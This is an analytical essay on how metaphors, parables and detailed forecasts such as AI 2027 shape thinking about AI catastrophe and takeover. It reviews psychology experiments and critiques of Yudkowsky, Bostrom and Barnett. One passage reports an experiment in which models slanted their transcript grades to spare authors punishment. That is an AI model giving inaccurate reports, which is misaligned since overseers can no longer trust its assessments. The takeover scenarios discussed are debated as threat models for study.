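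Whether the events are independent matters as much as their individual probabilities. Suppose the ten steps are equally likely to all have a 99 percent chance of success or all have a 61 percent chance. Each step still has an 80 percent chance on its own, but the chance that all ten succeed rises from 11 percent to about 46 percent. For the five routes, dependence can lower the chance that at least one succeeds. If all five first require an AI to escape human control, which has a 20 percent chance, and each then has a 50 percent chance, every route still has a 10 percent chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls from 41 percent to 19 percent.

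A danger can look too small when the argument for it has many steps, and too large when the argument lists many routes to it. Carlsmith's 2021 estimate of about 5 percent for a catastrophe from power-seeking AI came from multiplying six conditional probabilities, which ranged from 40 to 95 percent. Raising the first five by ten points each would have given about 12 percent. Slightly underestimating each probability could therefore have cut the estimate by more than half, though 5 percent may still be right.

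The name "fallacy" may be unfair, since multiplying conditional probabilities is correct. One reader of Yudkowsky's post recalled that top forecasters in a large prediction tournament did it all the time. Others disliked his offhand attack on Jeff Kaufman, who had broken down the chances of cryonics (freezing people in the hope of reviving them later) into about 30 parts. Kaufman responded in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), and one commenter thought his reply showed that he hadn't made the mistakes. Kaufman had also produced a revised estimate without the steps he considered very likely to succeed. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* is more careful, calling the fallacy "purported".

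Yudkowsky advises avoiding the method altogether. That seems excessive, since his own question about China requires people to take a story apart and examine each piece. A better rule might be to also estimate the outcome directly and look for the reason if the two answers are far apart.

### AI 2027

The best-known detailed story about the near future of AI is probably AI 2027, which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in April 2025. The story begins in 2025, and during 2027 AI progresses from fully automated coding to superintelligence. The chance that all of its details come true is almost zero. Its authors include the forecaster Eli Lifland and the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, who presumably knew this when they wrote it.

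People can check a detailed scenario against events, which is one reason to write one despite its lower probability. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) wrote that they had put a lot of effort into filling *AI 2027* with "concrete, falsifiable predictions" and could now use it as an additional way to forecast. In February 2026 they found that quantitative measures of progress were moving at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and in July they revised this to about 75 percent. Nobody could calculate such a figure for a claim as vague as "AI will change the world within a few decades."

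Tversky and Kahneman had noticed the same advantage. A forecast that inflation will be between 6 and 9 percent is less likely to be right than one of 3 to 12 percent, but it may be more useful. Someone who adds detail may therefore be accepting a greater risk of being wrong in order to tell people more.

The authors could also point to an earlier success, Kokotajlo's similar 2021 story "What 2026 Looks Like". Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that a reader who missed the date could take it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the following four years. Alexander also worked on AI 2027, so he isn't a neutral judge. One good story is some evidence of its author's judgment, but people are more likely to remember a scenario that came roughly true than the many that didn't.

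The obvious objection to AI 2027 comes from *Burdensome Details*. A sequence of plausible events, each causing the next, made the invasion of Poland persuasive, and it may also leave readers of AI 2027 more confident than the evidence allows. The scenario has two endings, which suggests that its authors don't regard the outcome as settled, but both follow the same earlier events. People can also easily mistake the date in the title for the authors' prediction. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project published a post on how its forecasts had changed since AI 2027, subtitled "Correcting common misunderstandings".

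The authors keep their forecasts separate from the story and revise them as evidence arrives. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo had recently moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Anyone who took the story's dates for his forecast at the start of the year would have been wrong by more than two years. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead shortened their forecasts slightly (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

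A much larger change came in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the best human researchers without AI. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence was a report by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. From it, they calculated that AI was already making progress at Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be.

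By this measure, reality was five months ahead of the story, although the benchmarks and other quantities that Lifland and colleagues had graded in the summer were behind it. Their forecasting model had done badly too. Even its most aggressive version had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November. On this point, the story may have been a better guide than the model. But a story can be nearly right about the pace of research and still be wrong about what follows. They also think that if such an AI exists soon, China will probably be able to steal its training method. That may well be true, but it needs separate evidence about espionage and computer security, which the METR report doesn't provide.

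### Examples of what is possible

The paperclip maximizer was originally a counterexample to the claim that all intelligent beings would be kind. A counterexample has to be coherent, but it doesn't have to be likely. Adding detail makes the exact story less probable, but it can strengthen the counterexample by showing that its parts are consistent with each other.

In a 2015 review article also called *Superintelligence*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel conceded that Bostrom and Yudkowsky's arguments had "some logical foundation", but complained that people often discuss arguments that very bad outcomes are possible as if they showed that those outcomes are likely. Goertzel had an interest in the matter because he was trying to build general AI himself, but his complaint is fair when someone makes a prediction from the orthogonality thesis alone. It is less fair as a criticism of Bostrom's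 full argument, which also relies on instrumental convergence and the difficulty of giving a machine the right goal.

A possible disaster can be worth preventing even if it is unlikely. In Goertzel's summary, Bostrom holds that even a 1 percent chance that human-level AI is close would be reason enough to take the risk seriously. But an example can't establish that the chance is even 1 percent. A disaster is possible whether its chance is one in ten or one in a billion, and a government would be right to spend a great deal on preventing it in the first case and almost nothing in the second.

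Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios could stimulate the imagination and establish that an outcome was feasible, but could be "highly misleading" as the main way of estimating its probability. One practical way to tell whether a story serves as an example of what is possible or as a forecast is to ask what would refute it. A contradiction would refute either, but a forecast can also fail because the predicted year ends without the event.

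## Experiments on metaphors and opinions about AI

Psychologists can test whether a metaphor changes people's opinions by giving two groups the same facts and changing only the metaphor. The best-known tests are about crime, and attempts to repeat them suggest a much smaller effect than the first results did. There are fewer experiments about AI, and some of them vary the topic of a message instead of its metaphor.

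### Crime as a beast or a virus

In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in Addison, an invented city. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half that it was a virus infecting the city, but the crime figures were the same. When asked what Addison should do, 74 percent of the beast group mainly suggested enforcement, such as more police or harsher penalties, compared with 56 percent of the virus group. The rest mainly suggested social reforms, such as better schools. This difference roughly matches how people say they would respond to a real beast, by hunting it down, and to a real virus, by looking for its source.

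In a second experiment, changing only one word in the report's first sentence, from "beast" to "virus", had almost the same effect. The words made no difference when people gave a synonym for one of them before reading a report without the metaphor. In two further experiments, people chose which issue to investigate. The metaphor affected their choice when it came in the first sentence but not in the last. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that a metaphor works by shaping how people interpret what they read next. For example, a city's weakened "defense systems" could suggest broken walls to someone thinking of a beast and poor immunity to someone thinking of a virus.

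Only 3 percent of the students in the first experiment named the metaphor as the most influential part of the report. Most named the crime figures, and many of them may have been right, since the choice of metaphor could have produced the gap of about 17 points between the groups by changing only 17 answers in every 100. That is still more than 3 percent, so the metaphor presumably influenced some students without their realising it.

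### Attempts to repeat the result

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2013), in *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, reported a similar effect when readers chose from a list of measures. Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, followed up with four experiments, one in the Netherlands and three in the United States. They added a neutral version ("Crime is a problem") and a version without the text's other metaphors, such as the weakened defences. In the first two experiments, they also asked participants for their preferences before showing them the text.

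None of the four experiments, the largest of which had 1,026 participants, showed an effect of the metaphor. Reading about crime made people favour enforcement more, whichever word the text used to describe it. In the first American experiment, the average number of enforcement measures among a reader's top two choices rose from 0.75 to 1.15.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that one of the five measures, neighbourhood watches and community outreach, had changed in meaning. On a scale from 0 (reform) to 100 (enforcement), 35 people had given it an average of 59 in the earlier study, but 242 people gave it an average of 37 in 2014. When Thibodeau and Boroditsky counted it as reform, the largest experiment by Steen and colleagues showed a difference of about 5 points in the expected direction, and so did a new experiment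 with 526 people. Under the old classification, the combined data showed a difference in the opposite direction. The new ratings are a good reason to reclassify the measure, but the result is fragile because its direction depends on how that one measure is classified.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky therefore ran another experiment without that item, in which 521 people chose between more street patrols and school reform. In the beast group, 61 percent chose patrols, compared with 53 percent in the virus group. They reported a statistically significant effect because more than half of the answers matched the metaphor. However, patrols were more popular overall, so a larger beast group would have raised the share of matching answers even if the metaphor had no effect. In a direct comparison of the two groups, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 8 percent of the time, above the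 usual 5 percent cutoff for significance.

| Experiment | Readers in the two groups | Chose enforcement after "beast" | Chose enforcement after "virus" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011: several phrases | 455 | 74% | 56% |
| Same study: one word | 246 | 71% | 54% |
| Same study: one word in the first sentence, choosing what to investigate | 178 | 40% | 22% |
| Same study: one word in the last sentence, choosing what to investigate | 172 | 31% | 36% |
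| Steen and colleagues, 2014: largest experiment, first choices, old classification | 697 | 53% | 55% |
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2015: patrols or school reform | 521 | 61% | 53% |

*A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning* (Christmann and Göhring, 2016) gave an equally uncertain result. The researchers asked 115 students and graduates for their own suggestions, as in the original experiment. The beast group favoured enforcement more often, and the researchers called this a successful replication. But they had left out the 26 percent of answers that mixed the two approaches equally. When they scored those answers as the original study had, the difference was not significant.

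The size of these experiments helps explain the disagreement. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 17-point difference, researchers need about 140 readers in each group, but for a 5-point difference they need roughly 1,500. None of these experiments had close to 1,500 readers per group. Their results are therefore consistent with a small effect or none, but they make an effect as large as the original unlikely.

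The effect of metaphor relative to political party has also changed. In 2011, Thibodeau and Boroditsky pointed out that the metaphor mattered more than party, because 48 percent of Republicans' answers favoured enforcement compared with 40 percent of everyone else's. In the patrols experiment four years later, 71 percent of Republicans and 49 percent of Democrats chose patrols, a gap almost three times as large as the one between the two metaphors.

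### Metaphor and vividness on other subjects

Metaphors in general might persuade people better than literal language. Sopory and Dillard (2002), in *The Persuasive Effects of Metaphor*, combined the experiments that had compared the two and found an average correlation of 0.07 with attitude change. If the groups are equal in size, about 56 percent of people who read the metaphor would be more persuaded than the average reader of the literal version, compared with 50 percent if metaphor had no effect. Later reviews have also found small average effects.

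Images such as the paperclip maximizer are both vivid and metaphorical, but one property can occur without the other. A photograph of a diseased lung is vivid without being a metaphor, while calling crime a virus is a metaphor that gives readers little to picture. Psychologists count information as vivid if it is concrete, emotionally interesting and easy to imagine. In 1982, Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the laboratory evidence on whether vivid information is more persuasive and concluded that the effect was "weak if existent at all". In 1988, Taylor and other colleagues suggested why many people still assume that vividness persuades. In two experiments, people judged vivid messages to be more persuasive, but those messages didn't change their own attitudes any more than dull ones did.

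Blondé and Girandola (2016), in *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness*, drew a more favourable conclusion from 43 experiments with 7,575 participants. On average, vivid messages moved attitudes by 0.31 standard deviations more than dull ones did, and intentions by 0.39. The effect on attitudes means that about 62 percent of people who saw a vivid message ended up more favourable than the average person who saw a dull one. This effect is small to medium, and larger than the 1982 review would suggest.

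Blondé and Girandola's average may be somewhat too high. They left out non-significant results when the original researchers hadn't reported enough figures to calculate an effect, and such omissions tend to raise an average. The experiments also varied a great deal. One, with 53 passers-by, compared neutral information with personal testimonials and found an effect of 1.52 on attitudes. Another, with 142 students, compared a scientific diagram with a photograph and found almost no effect.

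Vividness can even make an argument less persuasive. In one experiment, people who heard a recorded editorial in concrete language agreed with it less than those who heard an abstract version. The researchers thought the vivid material had distracted listeners from the argument. A drawing of a tentacled monster could easily likewise distract people from an argument about how language models work.

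These experiments measured attitudes and intentions, while the conjunction fallacy is about judgments of probability. A detailed story could therefore make a catastrophe seem more likely without making anyone more willing to support a law to prevent it.

### What people call AI, and how they rate it

Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020), in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, changed the description of an AI agent but not its behaviour. In their main study, 260 people used a conversational agent whose replies came from a hidden human operator. The operators didn't know which description each user had seen. Users rated the agent more highly when the description suggested low competence, as "toddler" does, than when it suggested high competence, probably because the agent exceeded low expectations and fell short of high ones. Before trying an agent, however,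 people were more attracted to descriptions that suggested high competence.

So the same metaphor can help before people use a system and hurt afterwards. These users could compare the description with the agent they were using. People who hear that a superintelligence would treat them like ants have no superintelligence to compare the description with, so their first impression may last longer.

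In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng and colleagues (2025) asked Americans for their own metaphors for AI and collected more than 12,000 responses over a year. They reasoned that metaphors can reveal attitudes people find hard to put into words. Some people described AI as a tool, some as an assistant or companion, and others as a threat to their livelihoods. The metaphors helped predict how much people trusted AI, but this doesn't show that the metaphors caused the trust or distrust. Someone who already fears for their job might call AI a thief because of that fear.

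### Whether talk of extinction crowds out other worries

Some critics say that stories about AI wiping out humanity distract people from the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. Overall, participants were more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe.

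When Hoes announced the result, she called the catastrophic scenarios "sci-fi doom". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post, objects to the phrase but points out that any bias it reveals would have worked against the finding. That point is reasonable, and the large sample makes it unlikely that the researchers missed a big distraction effect among their participants.

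The experiments are weaker evidence about institutions than about individuals. Survey respondents can report more worry about extinction without reporting less about anything else, but newspapers have limited space and regulators have limited budgets. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes claimed only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present ones.

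In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have failed to produce lasting public engagement. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't connect extinction to their own lives. They argue that messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raise more concern, and report that tests on 1,063 respondents support this. The team works in advocacy and communications, so it knows how campaigns operate but also has a professional interest in the choice of strategy.

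Both sets of findings could be right, because a headline about extinction may briefly make people more worried without getting any of them to write to a politician. But neither study isolates the effect of a metaphor, because messages about job loss and human extinction make different claims. To test the ant comparison, for example, researchers would have to give everyone the same argument about indifference and include the comparison for only half of them.

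### Images that specialists know well

None of these AI studies tested the paperclip maximizer, the literal genie or the shoggoth. The participants were users or members of the public, not alignment researchers, and they mostly saw a message once and gave their opinions immediately. But an alignment researcher may have heard the paperclip story many times, along with most of the objections to it.

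That familiarity could make the image harmless, as worn-out figures of speech usually are, or it could make it more influential. If a metaphor shapes how people interpret what comes next, an image that a researcher met early in their career has had years to do so. The evidence that order matters comes from two samples of fewer than 180 people reading one paragraph, so it can't settle the question. Researchers' own assurances wouldn't settle it either, since few of the people who read about Addison thought the metaphor had influenced them.

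Another gap is how effects change over time. Blondé and Girandola describe an experiment in which vivid information had no immediate effect on people's judgments but affected them later, when they had to recall what they had read. Tests that measure opinions only right after reading would not detect a delayed effect like this, or show whether an immediate effect had faded a week later.

To study meaning drift, it would be more useful to ask people what they think a metaphor means than whether it persuades them. Researchers could show one group Bostrom's 2003 paperclip passage, in which programmers make an unspecified mistake, and another group his 2014 factory version. They could then ask both groups how the AI got its goal and what would have prevented the disaster. If Gentner's account of analogy is right, many readers of the 2003 passage should say that somebody ordered the paperclips.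 Testing alignment researchers the same way would show whether familiarity prevents this mistake, but detecting a difference of only 5 percentage points between the groups would require about 3,000 alignment researchers.

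## Whether researchers reason better with metaphors or without them

Nobody appears to have tested whether alignment researchers reach better conclusions with metaphors or without them. Researchers have argued about it at length, though, and even those who object to metaphors use them freely.

### A chimpanzee or a golden retriever

In 2024 Matthew Barnett wrote that he disliked most analogies for AI risk. One of his examples was a podcast in which the researcher Ajeya Cotra compared shaping an AI to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when small but "could just tear off your face when it's an adult". Barnett asked why she hadn't picked a golden retriever. He thought listeners mistake such analogies for arguments and wrongly conclude that a specific, credible model of AI lies behind them.

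He accepted that the chimpanzee example shows that an AI could turn out badly despite a good upbringing, but he saw no reason to conclude from it that this was likely. He argued that someone who wants a probability should collect all the relevant cases, including the reassuring ones, and count them.

Counting is hard because, as one commenter told Barnett, people can always dispute which cases belong in the class. Suppose people raise ten species by hand and three are dangerous as adults, a rate of 30 percent. If only the four wild species count, and they include all three dangerous ones, the rate is 75 percent.

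The retriever and chimpanzee analogies are more useful together. People bred dogs for their temperament over thousands of years, and developers also select AI systems for how they behave, so the retriever is the closer match in this respect. But a chimpanzee becomes dangerous because it grows stronger than its keeper, which a retriever rarely does. Comparing the two raises the question of whether good behaviour that people selected in a weak system will last once the system is stronger than they are, though neither analogy is enough to answer it. Another commenter suggested always pairing analogies in this way.

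Barnett offered his own picture of the future, in which AIs are "born directly into our society" to fill "human-shaped holes". He said it was deliberately evocative and not an argument, but he also called it a straightforward extrapolation of current trends. A critic replied that extrapolating without a model is reasoning by analogy "with extra steps". The criticism has some merit, but people can check a year later whether a trend continued, which they can't do with a comparison to chimpanzees.

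In 2025, Barnett co-wrote a Mechanize essay that attacks Yudkowsky and Soares's book for its allegories but uses analogies of its own. The essay compares a well-behaved AI to a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. The cookies could be part of a plot to poison everyone, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence. This seems sensible because we already know a lot about coworkers, and hardly any of them are poisoners. But the dispute is about what AI systems are like, so the cookie analogy is as selective as the chimpanzee analogy.

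Mechanize's objection to comparing AI training with evolution is better because it gives a mechanism, and Cotra's comparison does not. Natural selection can change only the genome, which contains nothing that an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, adjusts all of a network's connections directly. Training should therefore resemble a person's upbringing more than the evolution of a species, and the results of upbringing are fairly predictable. For example, someone who grows up where everyone considers lending at interest immoral will probably think so too. However, medieval merchants whose Church banned interest did write contracts that disguised it, which looks rather like reward hacking. A critic can examine the claim about genomes and connections separately from the comparison with upbringing.

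### Where a comparison stops fitting

In Windows on Theory's *Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak (2023) granted that most popular metaphors have some truth in them and looked for where each one fails. "Stochastic parrot", a phrase critics coined for language models, accurately describes their training, since they learn to reproduce the patterns of existing text. The largest GPT-3 model guessed the next word or piece of a word with a probability of roughly 18 percent, only slightly better than the 14 percent of a model with about a thirteenth as many parameters. But it got 94 percent of three-digit subtractions right, compared with 9 percent for the smaller model, a jump nobody could have predicted from the parrot metaphor.

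Barak was less convincing about King Midas. He treated the story as a case of over-optimisation, a familiar problem in machine learning with familiar remedies, such as stopping training early. In the earlier example of Midas's budget, stopping early would work perfectly if the machine stopped when gold took up a third of the total. But the machine counts only gold, so somebody would need a second, more trustworthy measure to tell when Midas's welfare had started to fall.

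He quite liked the paperclip maximizer, which he understood much as Yudkowsky wanted it understood. He thought it conveyed its scenario well but found the scenario unlikely. He expected a highly intelligent AI to see the danger of pursuing one goal too far, and compared turning all of humanity's atoms into paperclips to burning all the fossil fuels in the earth. This comparison assumes that the AI has other values. Burning all the fossil fuels is foolish for people because they would lose other things they value, but the AI in the thought experiment values only paperclips.

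Barak objected to describing all AI as a new species. He was sure that some future AI would resemble a creature with its own goals, but doubted that most powerful AI would. He joked that the shoggoth is a perfect metaphor because nobody knows what shoggoths are, so everyone can agree that AI is one. The image later took on five different meanings, which supports his point.

### Names that sound literal

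Technical terms can mislead in the same way, and people are less likely to notice. On the website TurnTrout, the researcher Alex Turner quotes a 1976 complaint by the computer scientist Drew McDermott about programmers who named a piece of code "understand" and so assumed what they needed to show. McDermott advised them to call it G0034 and see whether they could still convince anyone that it understood something. Turner's own list of suspect terms includes "agent", "objective", "shoggoth" and "reward".

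"Reward" makes a good test. Suppose a network chooses between two doors and goes left with probability $p=1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $z$ is a number inside it that starts at 0. It goes left and earns a reward $R$. A simple learning rule then changes $z$ by

$$\Delta z=\alpha R\,(1-p),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. If $\alpha$ and $R$ are both 1, $z$ rises to 0.5 and the chance of going left rises from 50 to about 62 percent. The network itself never needs to receive $R$. The training program uses $R$ to alter the network, while the word "reward" suggests a treat that the network gets and enjoys. If researchers called $R$ the "update multiplier", the statement that a network wants a high $R$ would no longer sound true by definition, and someone would have to produce evidence for it.

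Such evidence may exist for some systems. Changing Lanes' *Book Review* describes an Anthropic experiment in which models graded transcripts. The models gave positive grades about 74 percent of the time when told that a negative grade would lead to punishment for the transcript's author, and 3 percent of the time when told that a positive grade would. The reviewer, who had been sceptical, decided that this was not yet a goal but "a gesture toward one". Researchers who use plain vocabulary can still reach that conclusion, but they have to argue for it.

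Turner admits that the usual terms help people communicate, and recommends substitutes mainly for private thought. Turner's substitute for "optimal" is "artifact equilibrated under policy update operations". Even this contains old metaphors, since "policy" comes from government and "equilibrated" from balancing scales. People draw conclusions about networks from the everyday meaning of "reward", but nobody does so from these older metaphors, so they do no harm.

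Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, made a related argument in a 2024 essay in *Science*, which Neil Selwyn summarises in *AI … Minding Our Language* (Critical Studies of Education & Technology). The terms "neural network", "machine learning" and "artificial intelligence" all compare AI to a mind. Mitchell warned that such language makes people more willing to replace human counsellors with chatbots and to take AI exam results at face value. A person who passes a medical exam has usually learned to talk to frightened patients too, because medical schools teach both. An AI that passes might also be good at talking to patients, but its exam score alone doesn't show that.

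According to Selwyn, Mitchell would keep metaphors but choose ones that present AI as computation that simulates particular tasks. "Simulate" isn't neutral either, because it makes some achievements sound less real than they are. Although a simulated storm produces no actual rain, simulated addition gives a real sum.

### What images are good for

The best evidence that metaphors help researchers comes from engineering. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025) argues that the field relies too much on comparing models to people, but credits the comparison with two major advances: training models to follow instructions, and chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its working before it answers, as a pupil might. Barak found the comparison less useful in another case. Children learn easy material first, which suggests that training a network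 on easy examples first should help a great deal, but he had yet to see a convincing demonstration that it does.

Researchers could try all of these ideas and keep the ones that worked, so an engineer who started from a bad metaphor only wasted some experiments. Nobody can run such experiments on superintelligence, so a bad metaphor can last for decades in arguments about it.

A metaphor can also correct a false assumption that a plain explanation leaves in place. *Too Many Metaphors*, a 2025 LessWrong post, argues that metaphors obscured most of what Yudkowsky said in a four-hour debate with the scientist Stephen Wolfram, and asks for plain statements of the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence instead. In the comments, though, the post's author described explaining AI risk to their father, starting with a plain account of the basics. He agreed that it was risky to give powerful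 tools to people with different values, but he didn't think this threatened everyone's survival, because he assumed the danger must come from other people. The author then said that someone who builds a highway over an anthill doesn't hate the ants, and this helped, though it was only one conversation.

Plain statements can be wrong too. The post said that current "utility functions" don't lead AI to treat people as morally valuable. A reader objected that current AI systems have no utility functions in the technical sense, and that the post was itself calling for literalism. The author agreed and reworded the claim. The exchange still shows an advantage of plain statements, since one comment was enough to find the error and one reply to fix it, whereas critics of a parable first have to agree on what it claims.

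In *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, which lists 55 comparisons, Maas (2023) doubts that policymakers could avoid analogies. Courts often have to fit a new technology into old law. For example, artists who sued the makers of image generators called the software a collage tool that stores compressed copies of their work. Others compared it to an inspector who measures paintings without copying them, and under that comparison the training could be lawful.

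Maas points out that literal definitions have also failed. The Outer Space Treaty banned countries from putting nuclear weapons in orbit, but the Soviet Union later developed a system that could carry them through space without technically orbiting.

Maas argues that no metaphor is wrong, only more or less suitable for some purpose. This is reasonable when a legislature is deciding whether to regulate AI as a product or a service, but less so when someone uses a metaphor to make a prediction. If someone uses the ants to argue that a particular AI will be indifferent to people, that prediction can be wrong. Maas also cites the 2011 experiment on describing crime as a beast or a virus, though later tests suggest the effect is much smaller. One of his practical suggestions is to ask what other metaphor the speaker could have chosen, which is the question Barnett asked about the golden retriever.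 That suggestion doesn't depend on the experiment.

### The parables in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares use parables to introduce claims that they then argue for in the chapters. MIRI put further discussion online, including details that "weren't essential to the book". In *Logic, Parables, and Argument*, Govier and Ayers (2012) suggest asking what a parable's message is, whether the story gives reasons for it, and whether those reasons are good.

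*The end is nigh* (Ball, 2025) retells one of the book's parables, in which each species has a god and the gods compete for dominion. Two million years ago, an obscure ape god announces that he has already won. The other gods, whose creatures have venom or can spread disease, don't understand why. The message is that intelligence beats other advantages, and the argument for it is based on what happened to our species. That is a fairly good reason, although Carlsmith points out that culture and large groups may explain much of our success.

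Another parable is about alien birds that care how many stones are in their nests. It conveys that a mind could have values that look arbitrary to us, and being able to imagine such birds is reason enough to accept that. But the book's argument also requires that a system trained on human writing will have values as strange as the birds', and the parable gives no reason to think so.

In a third metaphor, Aztec warriors wait confidently for the Spanish, unaware that guns exist. The point is that a stronger opponent may have weapons nobody can foresee. In reality, smallpox and the Spaniards' local allies did much of the damage, but the Aztecs couldn't have foreseen smallpox either.

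Ball noticed that the sceptics in Yudkowsky and Soares's stories tend to scoff at a wiser, more alarmed character and then die horribly. Those deaths are not evidence for the alarmed side, because Yudkowsky and Soares invented them.

Reviewers disagreed about whether the parables worked. Ball compared them to a school play about road safety. A Washington Post review, excerpted in the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Could AI be a truly apocalyptic threat?*, said they "sometimes read like gibberish". Transformer's *Book Review* criticized the prose but found the parables "often effective at conveying the point". In *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris said he enjoyed the writing and called the first two parts the best explanation of the basic case for a general audience. In *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, another semi-outsider review*, a reader who had wanted a simple,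 clear argument said the book mostly provided one.

Several reviewers who disagreed about the style found the same gap in the argument. Ball thought the book skipped how present AI would lead to a system that could kill everyone. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, counted two sentences in the introduction on "fast takeoff", a rapid jump from below human ability to far above it. Shlegeris accepted something like the claim that superintelligence would kill everyone if someone built it with today's techniques in a world like today's. But he saw no argument that the AI systems and experience people gain in the meantime wouldn't change the outcome. A review in Lawfare listed three questions the book leaves open, including what happens before the first superhuman AI.

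The metaphors of the birds, the Aztecs and the ape god don't fill that gap. According to Collier, a fast takeoff plays a major part in the book's long story about an AI named Sable, but a story can include one without giving a reason to expect it. In reply to an earlier version of Collier's review, Yudkowsky said his arguments don't depend on a fast takeoff, but Collier still thinks they do.

The book's online appendix answers the point about gradual progress with another analogy. If people tried to enslave dragons, it would hardly matter how quickly the dragons grew, because the adults would "look at each other and nod and then roast you". Mechanize replied that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether slow growth would make them safer. That reply is weak because imaginary creatures can still illustrate an argument. It is more useful to examine the analogy's assumptions that dragons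 hide their intentions until they are strong and that their keepers can't change those intentions in the meantime. Researchers can at least begin to test both assumptions on present AI systems. Mechanize's better evidence is that models became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5, though none of those models was powerful enough to overpower people.

Analogies can also draw people into arguing about the wrong subject. Transformer's review criticized the book for not explaining why people keep monkeys around. A reader made a good point in reply, that more than half of primate species are endangered, but neither side learned anything about AI from the exchange.

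### Five remedies

People have tried or proposed five ways to get the benefit of a metaphor with less confusion. The evidence on how well these worked is mostly anecdotal.

| Remedy | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rename the image | LessWrong's "squiggle maximizer" | Some readers rejected the new name, and LessWrong now has an entry under each |
| Use several images | Paperclips, stamps and strawberries | Readers can misunderstand all three in the same way |
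| State the claim beside the image | Hawking's answer about the anthill | Retellings kept the point about competence but sometimes dropped the condition about goals |
| Say where the analogy stops | Tetraspace's remark that the shoggoth needn't be evil | Two months later, Farrell still took the meme to mean that AI might devour us |
| Drop the image | Mechanize's essay | It criticised allegories, then used cookies |

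Renaming may work better before a name becomes popular. McDermott joked that researchers on "mechanical translation" might have kept their government funding if they had called their work "word-by-word text manipulation". Making Science Public's *AI metaphor studies* (2025, since updated) mentions a 2026 article by Inie, Zukerman and Bender that identifies eight ways of describing AI as if it were human and advises writers on how to avoid them. Nobody yet knows whether researchers who follow such advice reason any better.

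A LessWrong commenter blamed the constant reuse of paperclips for the factory misreading and argued that a listener's errors would cancel out if people used several different images. This works only if the errors differ from image to image. Suppose each image leads 40 percent of readers to think that someone ordered the product, and one clear example corrects a reader. After three images with independent errors, about 6 percent would still be wrong. If the same readers misread every image, the figure stays at 40 percent. People buy stamps and strawberries just as they buy paperclips, so those images would help less than Yudkowsky's heaps of dust specks, which nobody would order.

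Murray Shanahan and colleagues proposed a better-matched pair of metaphors for chatbots, according to Imperial College London's *Altering our language can help us deal with the intelligence of chatbots*. In the simpler metaphor, the chatbot is an actor playing one character, while in the other it maintains many possible characters at once. Someone who knew only the first might expect a chatbot to have one settled personality, and the second corrects that expectation.

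Researchers can also test an argument by replacing an image with a meaningless label, as McDermott did with "understand". The sentence "The assistant is only a mask on a shoggoth, so it will turn on us" gives no reason to expect betrayal once "G0034" replaces "a shoggoth". But "an agent that values only paperclips has no reason of its own to value people" remains just as true when "G0034" replaces "paperclips".
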